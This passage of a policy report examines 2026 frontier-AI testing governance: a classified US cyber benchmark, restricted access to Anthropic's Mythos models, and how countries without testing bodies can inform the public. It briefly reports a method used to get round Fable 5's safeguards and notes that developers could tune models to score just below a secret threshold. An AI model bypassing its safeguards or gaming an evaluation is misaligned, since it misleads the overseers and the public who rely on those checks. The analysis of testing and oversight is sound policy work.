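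Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the California office that receives the incident reports. This is a reason for some caution about the report's praise for the parts of the law that trust developers. Its criticism of the parts that check them is more persuasive, because developers have little to gain from stronger checks.

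On the four conditions of credibility, these laws guarantee that some threshold exists and that someone has tested the model against it. The EU also pushes companies towards precise thresholds. Neither the EU nor California gives independent researchers the right to repeat a test. The public learns a result's limits only if the company includes them in its summary.

### A secret threshold for cyber abilities

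President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for informing the public.

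The order also called for a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can find out whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, government access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and others describe it as a period before public release, which comes later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that provides access for three days is within the terms.

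The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, lists ways a review of AI models could miss risks. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would be a target for attackers.

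The order expressly avoids requiring a licence or approval before release, but developers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. According to Forlini, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again.

### Is the framework still unpublished?

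On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

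The next day, staff went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that did not attend might have to decide whether to join without having read the rules.

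Three weeks later, the NSA's deputy director still did not say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the process. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had not released the framework.

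Later coverage gives no sign of a change. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, still described the label as having no public definition and the partner scheme as having no established criteria.

The secret threshold may be precise, and the NSA may measure models against it very well, but nobody outside the process can tell. Outsiders can't repeat the test, and the government has published nothing about its margin of error or what happens if a model falls just below the threshold. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so if the government announced that a model was not a covered frontier model, the public would learn nothing about its usefulness for making biological weapons.

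### Did the US testing centre stop publishing?

CAISI, the US testing centre, used to be the obvious place to look for public results. The government has since renamed it CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate still includes leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Two members of Congress then wrote to the administration. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked it to let the centre publish as much as possible. Khanna (2026), the senior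 Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why it had blocked the centre's reports. Both letters rely on press reports, so they don't independently confirm the instruction to pause. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Taken literally, that last claim is wrong. The centre's publication list on NIST's website includes a July assessment, done jointly with the UK, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. It also includes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives a market value from 17 July, so it came out more than a month after the reported order.

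All the models in these newer reports are Chinese. This is consistent with a narrower pause covering American models but doesn't prove one, because the centre rarely published results for American models before June either. In May, NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Very few of these evaluations became public. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

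Khanna's more specific complaint, that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, is better supported. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general abilities, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship.

That assessment is also an odd source of public information about American models, because it uses them for comparison. These are its results on two hacking tests, with the American developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off:

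| Model | ExploitBench (% of goals reached) | CTF-Archive (% of puzzles solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are nearly level on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive. If the government drew its line at 50% on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview would be a covered frontier model. If it drew the line at 60% on CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 would also be covered. The choice of test can therefore determine which companies the label affects, and because the benchmark is secret, the public doesn't know which test the government chose.

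The GLM-5.2 report does well on three of the four conditions. CAISI describes its tests, gives margins of error, and explains that it ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developer's scores to rule out mistakes. Other testers can download the same model and repeat the tests. But the report gives no threshold to compare these careful measurements with. The US government has set a threshold separately, but it does not publish the measurements for it.

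The centre's independence has become doubtful too. According to Khanna, one director left after four days in April and another resigned in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. By 8 November, ABC News was reporting that staff answered to the White House and that the centre had no permanent leader. The centre might still test models honestly under these conditions, but would find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed the administration.

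### The case for secrecy

Testers have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. They need realistic targets to find out whether a model can break into well-defended systems, and those targets may contain flaws that nobody has fixed. Publishing the tasks would give attackers a list of things to try.

Published tasks also lose their value as tests because they can end up in training data, which was OpenAI's concern about ExploitBench. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. That risk matters more here because crossing the threshold brings delay and scrutiny.

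Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that cryptography showed long ago that public scrutiny builds trust. The algorithms that protect US government systems are public, and people trust them because outsiders have spent years trying to break them. Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing centre and now runs an AI company, considers the classified benchmark a good first step but wants the centre to publish a second tier of evaluations alongside it.

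Cryptography is a good argument for publishing the method, the scoring rules and the meaning of the threshold, but a poor one for publishing the tasks. A cipher stays secure after publication because its security depends on a secret key, which users can change. Test questions are more like the key than the algorithm, since anyone who has them can prepare the answers. Taylor's public tier would also start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of AI-made material, so at first it wouldn't help explain the cyber threshold.

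None of the arguments for a secret benchmark justifies hiding the voluntary framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require the government to publish or withhold the framework. The framework covers matters such as who may take part, how long access lasts and how partners qualify, which would help an attacker very little. One critic in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) accepted that classifying the benchmark might be reasonable but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works."

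A public list of models under review could reveal a developer's release plans to competitors. That is a fair reason for leaving each model off the list until it is released, but not for withholding the rules.

Calls for publication have come from different political camps. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the covered companies or the logic behind any outcome. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text released, and that developers of open models had largely missed the preview. Small developers' complaint is practical, since they have to guess at rules that some large companies have read and can plan their next models around.

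### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), FAS also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside has the standing to point out a mistake. In the joint exercises, Singapore's maths score was too low until the institutes compared their code, a check that isn't possible when a single tester runs a classified test.

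The officials whom the NSA director must consult are only a weak check. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. The NSA also has some stake in the result. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA is therefore judging products that its own staff may want to use, though this doesn't mean it will judge them wrongly.

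FAS proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models against the standard. The agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. FAS also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It concedes that the extra step would take time and money.

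Under the plan, a second team would have to run the test or at least review the records, which would probably catch technical errors. The plan would do less to ensure independence, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. Their reports on the benchmark would presumably also be classified, so the public would be told that two groups of cleared experts had agreed but could not see what they had agreed on.

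That would still be better than the current arrangement, at least for Americans. People in other countries have even less information. In August, Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.

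## What happened in places that could not test Claude Mythos?

Governments outside the United States had already learned in April 2026 how much depends on whom a developer gives access to its models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not plan to release it to the public. AISI, the British institute, tested it and published the results within a week. Most other governments could not test the model themselves and could only read about it.

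An authority may be unable to test a model because it lacks the staff and tools (capacity), because the developer has not given it the model (access), or because no law lets it insist on a test (legal power). These gaps are easy to confuse because in each case the public sees only that the authority has no results of its own.

### Who received the model in April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain important software. They all received access so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar models, not so that they could tell the public how dangerous the model was.

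People without access could still check some evidence. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed, among them a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Any competent security researcher can study that fix. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April.

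This is good evidence that the model could find flaws that people had missed for decades. It doesn't show how often the model failed, or whether it could carry out a whole attack.

### Britain's results after six days

AISI's evaluation came out within six days of the announcement, according to Tech Policy Press, and the British government sent an open letter to business leaders two days later.

AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles; no model could solve any of them before April 2025. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this failure is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the attack.

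AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs.

A cyber agency could have given all of that advice in March, without the test. The test added a reason to act quickly and indicated that organisations with small, weakly defended networks were most exposed. But AISI could not announce that the model had crossed Anthropic's cyber threshold, because Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its policy two months earlier.

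Others also left out the limits when they retold the result. Months later, the think tank CEPA wrote that AISI had warned Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI had tested no real infrastructure, and the model had failed the one simulation that included industrial equipment.

AISI also updated its public estimate of how fast AI cyber abilities were doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of even the faster trend. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

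### What European authorities could say

Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in the EU that April. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, but it had not been able to test the model. BSI head Claudia Plattner called it an urgent question whether such powerful tools would reach the open market. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office had regular talks with the company but did not say whether it had access to Mythos.

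Germany's national authority told business owners that there was an urgent question, while British owners learned what the model had done in tests. German owners could also read AISI's report.

The AI Office later went further. Its head, Lucilla Sioli, said that "in our analysis of the model" it had significant capabilities, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She also confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. The analysis must therefore have relied on evidence from others, such as Anthropic's claims or AISI's tests. Relying on such evidence is reasonable, but an authority that does so should name it. Otherwise people may think that a second team has tested the model and reached the same conclusion.

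The Decoder attributes Europe's position mainly to a lack of capacity. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it could pay above the usual rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but it had struggled to fill key posts the previous autumn because its hiring took months and candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime.

Limited legal power was also a problem. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. A release would have brought binding duties. This is debatable, because under EU guidelines a company's internal use of a model can also count as placing it on the market, for example if a service offered in the EU depends on it. In any case, the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August.

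Until then the Commission had to request access, and its officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to do so, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic offered ENISA access in early June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides then had to agree on how to keep the model secure on the European side, which depends partly on capacity.

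### Countries outside Europe and the United States

CEPA writes that AISI was the only non-American body with access to Mythos to judge its safety. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Kenya all belong to the same international testing network as Britain and had worked with AISI on joint exercises. They had testing bodies, but without access to the model, their officials could only relay AISI's findings. They could not investigate anything AISI had left out, such as how the model behaves in Japanese or Swahili.

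The United Arab Emirates is not on CEPA's list of countries with a safety institute. In September, the technology site tbreak told readers there that they could use Claude Fable 5.1, a public model from Anthropic, but that only US organisations could use its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had posted no notice specific to the country. The tbreak product guide helps readers decide what to buy but does not assess the danger.

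Organisations in some of these places may have received Mythos Preview without their governments getting it. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, which it did not name. The partners included power, water and healthcare providers. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A water company with Mythos can find security flaws in its own software, which makes its customers safer. But the company has no duty to tell the public how capable the model is, and it probably does not want to publish the flaws.

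### The American export order in June

The US government asked Anthropic in the spring not to give Mythos to more organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The government used its legal power in June.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5, the public version, passes some questions on subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic released it only to selected defenders.

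Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure it complied, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a workaround.

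Anthropic also pointed out that AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down, but its statement at least gave reasons that people could examine, while the letter that took the models away from everyone gave no reasons.

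On 26 June, the US government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU had lost its promised access within days of the offer. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone would need in a shared crisis.

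Other companies were also under pressure. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that, by August, CNBC's sources were saying the government decided who could join both companies' restricted programmes. The White House called participation voluntary.

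### Why didn't the UK get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable US organisations got access and that Anthropic gave no public explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to include more partners, some of them abroad.

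Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) states that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Even without access to Mythos, AISI could therefore test Fable 5.1 after its release, like any other customer, and learn how well the safeguards worked. But if Fable 5.1 fails at a hacking task, the safeguards may have stopped it, so the failure is weak evidence of what the model can do. To compare a model with a capability threshold, a tester needs the version with the safeguards off.

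AISI also lost the chance to report problems before the launch. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed in time.

British officials avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that AISI still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, was harsher, writing that an institute that depends on companies volunteering for tests "has no teeth" and calling for compulsory independent testing.

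A British law that applied only to products on sale in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. To solve the problem, the law would have needed to cover the underlying model, which Anthropic was selling to the British public as Fable 5.1.

A likely reason for Anthropic's decision emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a senior official's explanation that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request affected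 Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had released two days earlier. Anthropic still did not confirm that a request was the reason.

On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the UK had worked closely with the US on this and was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But he also said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

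### Capacity, access or legal power?

While the UK was losing access, the EU was gaining it. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. By then the two were in these positions:

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | More than 100 technical staff at AISI | More than 125 staff at the AI Office in April, with trouble hiring specialists |
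| Access in April | Mythos Preview | None |
| Access in mid-September | GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Legal power | None; developers take part voluntarily | Enforceable duties since 2 August |

Testing capacity alone does not explain who got a model. AISI had the best testers outside the US and got Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic passed it over in September even though its testing ability had not declined. Capacity still affects what an authority can do with a model once it has access. The AI Office began enforcing its new powers with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, and ENISA is not a large organisation either.

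Legal power doesn't explain the EU's progress very well. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA in June, two months before the Commission could enforce anything. The approaching deadline and a May letter from 30 members of the European Parliament may have helped, but the Commission has not said whether they did. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, while access to Mythos took five months from Anthropic's first announcement. Both companies faced the same law, so something else must explain the difference, such as the companies' own choices, the sensitivity of the models or the American order in June.

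US government consent fits the events better than either of these. Access narrowed after the June order and around the time of the September request, and widened when the government changed its mind. But this doesn't easily explain why AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time as it missed out on Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US officials had finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1, or perhaps the two companies behaved differently. Without a public record of the American reviews, outsiders can't tell. Mythos was also an unusual model from a company in a long dispute with the US government, so its history is a weak guide to how a less contentious release would go.

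"Access" can also mean several things. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If the model's safeguards were on, ENISA had the same problem that AISI had with Fable 5.1. An announcement that an agency "has access" should therefore specify the version and whether the safeguards were off.

It is harder still to show that testing made anyone safer. British companies got better information than German ones in April, but to know whether it helped, someone would have to compare how many companies in each country then fixed their systems or suffered attacks. No institute outside the US, other than AISI itself, had both the model and the chance to repeat AISI's work. The American testing centre published scores for Mythos Preview in July, but they came from different tests. People in Berlin or Nairobi who relied on the British finding about whole-network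 attacks were relying on ten attempts by one team.

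## What can a country without a testing body tell its public?

Germany and Kenya have institutes that could one day check such a finding themselves, but most countries don't. The international testing network has nine member countries plus the EU. China and India have institutes outside it, and Germany announced its own in August 2026, which brings the total to twelve countries. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts eleven, including Britain. On either count, about 180 countries have no testing body, although the EU's AI Office covers part of the gap in Europe.

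A country can have an AI safety institute and still be unable to test a frontier model. Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute on 8 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), it began as a "virtual" unit that draws on two existing agencies. A ministry spokesperson described the unit as operational by early August. A month later, four cities were still competing to host the institute. Wählisch (2026) pointed out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government had not decided what would happen when the institute's researchers found a serious risk. If one of the world's richest countries starts this late and on this small a scale, poorer countries will need guidance to give their citizens before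 they can test models themselves.

### What the other governments lack

Money is the easiest shortage to measure. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists what governments allocated to their institutes in 2025: $82 million in the US, $65 million in the UK, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety was about $2 million and Brazil's about $7 million. The budgets may cover different things, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

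Computing power is scarce too. About 75% of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, are in the US and another 15% are in China. But testing needs much less computing power than training does. Running HELM, Stanford's large set of language-model tests, on 30 models cost $38,001 in fees for the closed models and took about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open ones. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the total would be under $100,000, or about 5% of India's allocation. Tests of agents cost more per model, but a middle-income country could still afford some of them. In the poorest countries, as Dias acknowledges, hunger and armed conflict compete for even small sums.

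Staff are harder to get. Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and describes a steady loss of skilled people to richer countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds that government agencies lack people who can evaluate models or write contracts to buy them.

These governments also have little bargaining power. When the EU applied its AI Act to foreign companies, it faced threats of tariffs. Dias expects that developing countries with similar laws might face the same threats, which most couldn't withstand. They also have little say in the rules others write. In a 2024 UN survey of seven international AI governance efforts outside the UN, 118 countries belonged to none. Kenya is the only developing country in the testing network.

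Cai and Guan doubt that frontier testing should come first, because the urgent uses of AI in many of these countries are in farming, health and schools. They recommend starting with data protection and transparent procurement and leaving model evaluation to the third and last phase. That order is sensible for building institutions, but a frontier model can attack a hospital in a poor country long before the government starts evaluating models, and the hospital's managers will want to know what to do.

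### Five ways to have something to say

A government that can't test a frontier model still has several options, and each one supports a different kind of statement.

| What the government does | What it can truthfully say | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on another country's test | "The British institute tested this version and found the following" | Whether the result holds locally or for later versions |
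| Pools capacity with its neighbours | "Our joint team tested it" | Anything about models the developer won't share |
| Tests a downloadable model | "We ran this model and it did the following" | What the leading closed models can do |
| Demands evidence from suppliers | "The supplier has stated this under contract" | Whether models it doesn't buy are dangerous |
| Gives advice that needs no threshold | "Do this whether or not the model is dangerous" | Everything about the model |

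### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines regulators have used each other's work for decades. Around 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for assessing medical products, according to Vellum's *New WHO-Listed Authorities Aim to Strengthen Global Access to Quality-Assured Medical Products*. But a survey by the World Health Organization (WHO) found that using other regulators' work is especially common among well-resourced regulators.

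WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) sets out the rules for reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to somebody else's assessment but makes its own decision and remains accountable for it. Recognition, which usually needs a binding legal basis, goes further because the regulator accepts the other's decision without assessing the product again.

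Suppose a European regulator has approved a heart tablet, and a tropical country wants to rely on its assessment. The country's regulator first checks that the tablet on offer has the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use. WHO calls this "sameness" and wants regulators to verify it every time. The regulator then asks whether the European findings apply at home. If heat and humidity might spoil the tablets, European storage data aren't enough and the manufacturer has to supply more.

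When one regulator relies on another abroad, WHO encourages the one relied on to publish its assessment reports in a common language. The relying regulator should disclose whom it relies on and why. It also needs capable staff of its own, and WHO wants it to spend the effort it saves on work that nobody abroad can do, such as monitoring products already in use.

WHO also checks the regulators. By December 2025, it had approved 41 authorities from 39 countries as fit for others to rely on, including Indonesia's, the first stand-alone agency from a middle-income country (WHO, 2025). AI testing has no such list, so a government choosing between a British result and an American one must judge the testers for itself.

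### Does this work for AI?

The sameness check carries over well to AI, where it matters even more than in medicine because a developer can replace the model behind an online service overnight, whereas a tablet doesn't change after the patient buys it. The older version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version completed it in 6. The check would have to cover the model's version, its safeguards and the tools it can use. A borrowed finding should therefore carry a version number and a test date, and a government should stop applying it to the current model once the developer changes the version.

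Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. If a medicines regulator hasn't published a report, the manufacturer can supply one, and the original regulator can share confidential material with the manufacturer's consent. AI institutes could copy this arrangement, but manufacturers cooperate because they need a licence to sell their product, and few governments have that leverage over an AI developer. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI website, warned that test results may be too sensitive, commercially or for national security, for institutes to share freely. A government that has seen only a secret result can tell its citizens that an ally is worried, but they then have to trust both governments without seeing the evidence.

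How well a finding applies in other countries depends on what the institute tested. A finding that a model can break into a certain kind of computer network probably holds in most countries, because businesses everywhere use much of the same software and an attacker can give the model instructions in English. But evidence that the model's safeguards work may not apply elsewhere. The network's joint tests found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, so a reassuring British result could be wrong for users in Dhaka.

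A country without a testing body can cheaply check a model's safeguards in its own language, because it needs only ordinary customer access to the public version. Suppose native speakers try 200 harmful requests in the national language and the model refuses 170 of them (85%). In English it refuses 188 out of 200 (94%). The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 if the two sets of requests are independent. The government could then report that the safeguards are weaker in its own language, which institutes abroad might never have checked.

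A medicines regulator that relies on another country's tests can protect patients directly by keeping a bad product out of its pharmacies. An AI regulator can ban a model at home, but criminals abroad can still use it to attack the country's hospitals. Relying on another country's AI tests therefore often produces only information, which helps if people act on it.

Governments citing someone else's tests should also be careful to repeat only the measurements, not the verdict. AISI's "3 of ten attempts" means the same in any country, but "the model has crossed the threshold" depends on whose threshold it is. A country that repeats that claim has adopted the threshold behind it, perhaps without noticing.

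Finally, a country may have no foreign test results to borrow. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from the UK's AISI, every country that relied on British results risked losing them too. A government that relies on one foreign institute should decide in advance what it will tell the public when that institute has no result.

### Pooling capacity in a region

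Southern African countries assess some medicines together in a scheme called ZAZIBONA, named after its first members, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. The group makes a recommendation and each country then decides for itself, whereas in the EU's equivalent the regional decision is binding.

The EU is also the clearest example of countries pooling AI testing. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra can inform 27 governments, including small ones such as Malta's that would struggle to get access to either model on their own. But a joint team still has to wait for the developer to give it access, as ENISA did for Mythos.

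Other regions have mostly produced documents, such as ASEAN's voluntary guide to AI governance and the African Union's continental AI strategy. Cai and Guan argue that such guidance can't make up for a lack of technical staff in member states. The countries that most need to pool their resources are also the least able to pay for it.

One proposal is to place three to five certified technical regulators in each of the least developed countries within three years. Ten countries would then have 30 to 50 specialists between them, at most half of AISI's technical staff. That would be enough for a useful joint team, but if the specialists worked separately in ten capitals, they would probably spend their time on procurement and data protection.

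Their plan also includes a shared computing centre in each region with at least 10,000 high-end GPUs, far more than testing requires. Dias estimates that testing takes four to eight GPUs for medium to large models and a few dozen for very large ones. A region that wants to test models should hire people before it builds a data centre.

Cai and Guan want neighbouring countries to recognise each other's testing tools and pilot results, starting with health, education, agriculture and climate, digital identity, and cross-border payments. None of these areas directly covers hacking or weapons. Their plan could soon help a minister tell the public whether a medical chatbot works, but it wouldn't help with a frontier threshold for years. Singapore, which has an institute, wants to go further. In September, its foreign minister said countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new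 international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

### Testing models that anyone can download

A government doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model with public weights. It could download GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that the American testing centre assessed in July, and try to reproduce some of the scores. Free software from the British and Singaporean institutes automates much of the work. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and run deeper ones only where those find something.

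Cai and Guan warn that "free to download is emphatically not free to use", since running a large model takes GPUs and engineers. Developers also rarely publish the training data, so a tester can measure what the model does but can't rule out that the test answers were in that data.

Local tests of downloadable models can suggest that closed models have a dangerous capability, but can't rule it out. If a downloadable model can break into a test network, it's reasonable to assume that the leading closed models, which are usually more capable, can too. If it fails, the closed models might still succeed. The downloadable model may matter more for local crime, since users can strip out its safeguards and no company can cut off their access.

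India has good examples of testing that only locals could do well. Tattle Civic Tech, a civil society group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities, who wrote and checked more than 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. Other Indian researchers adapted a standard test of bias that had no questions about caste. Before running it, they had to rewrite questions, translate them into seven languages and have people check the translations. Neither project concerned a frontier threshold, but the same people could check a frontier model's safeguards.

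### Asking suppliers for evidence

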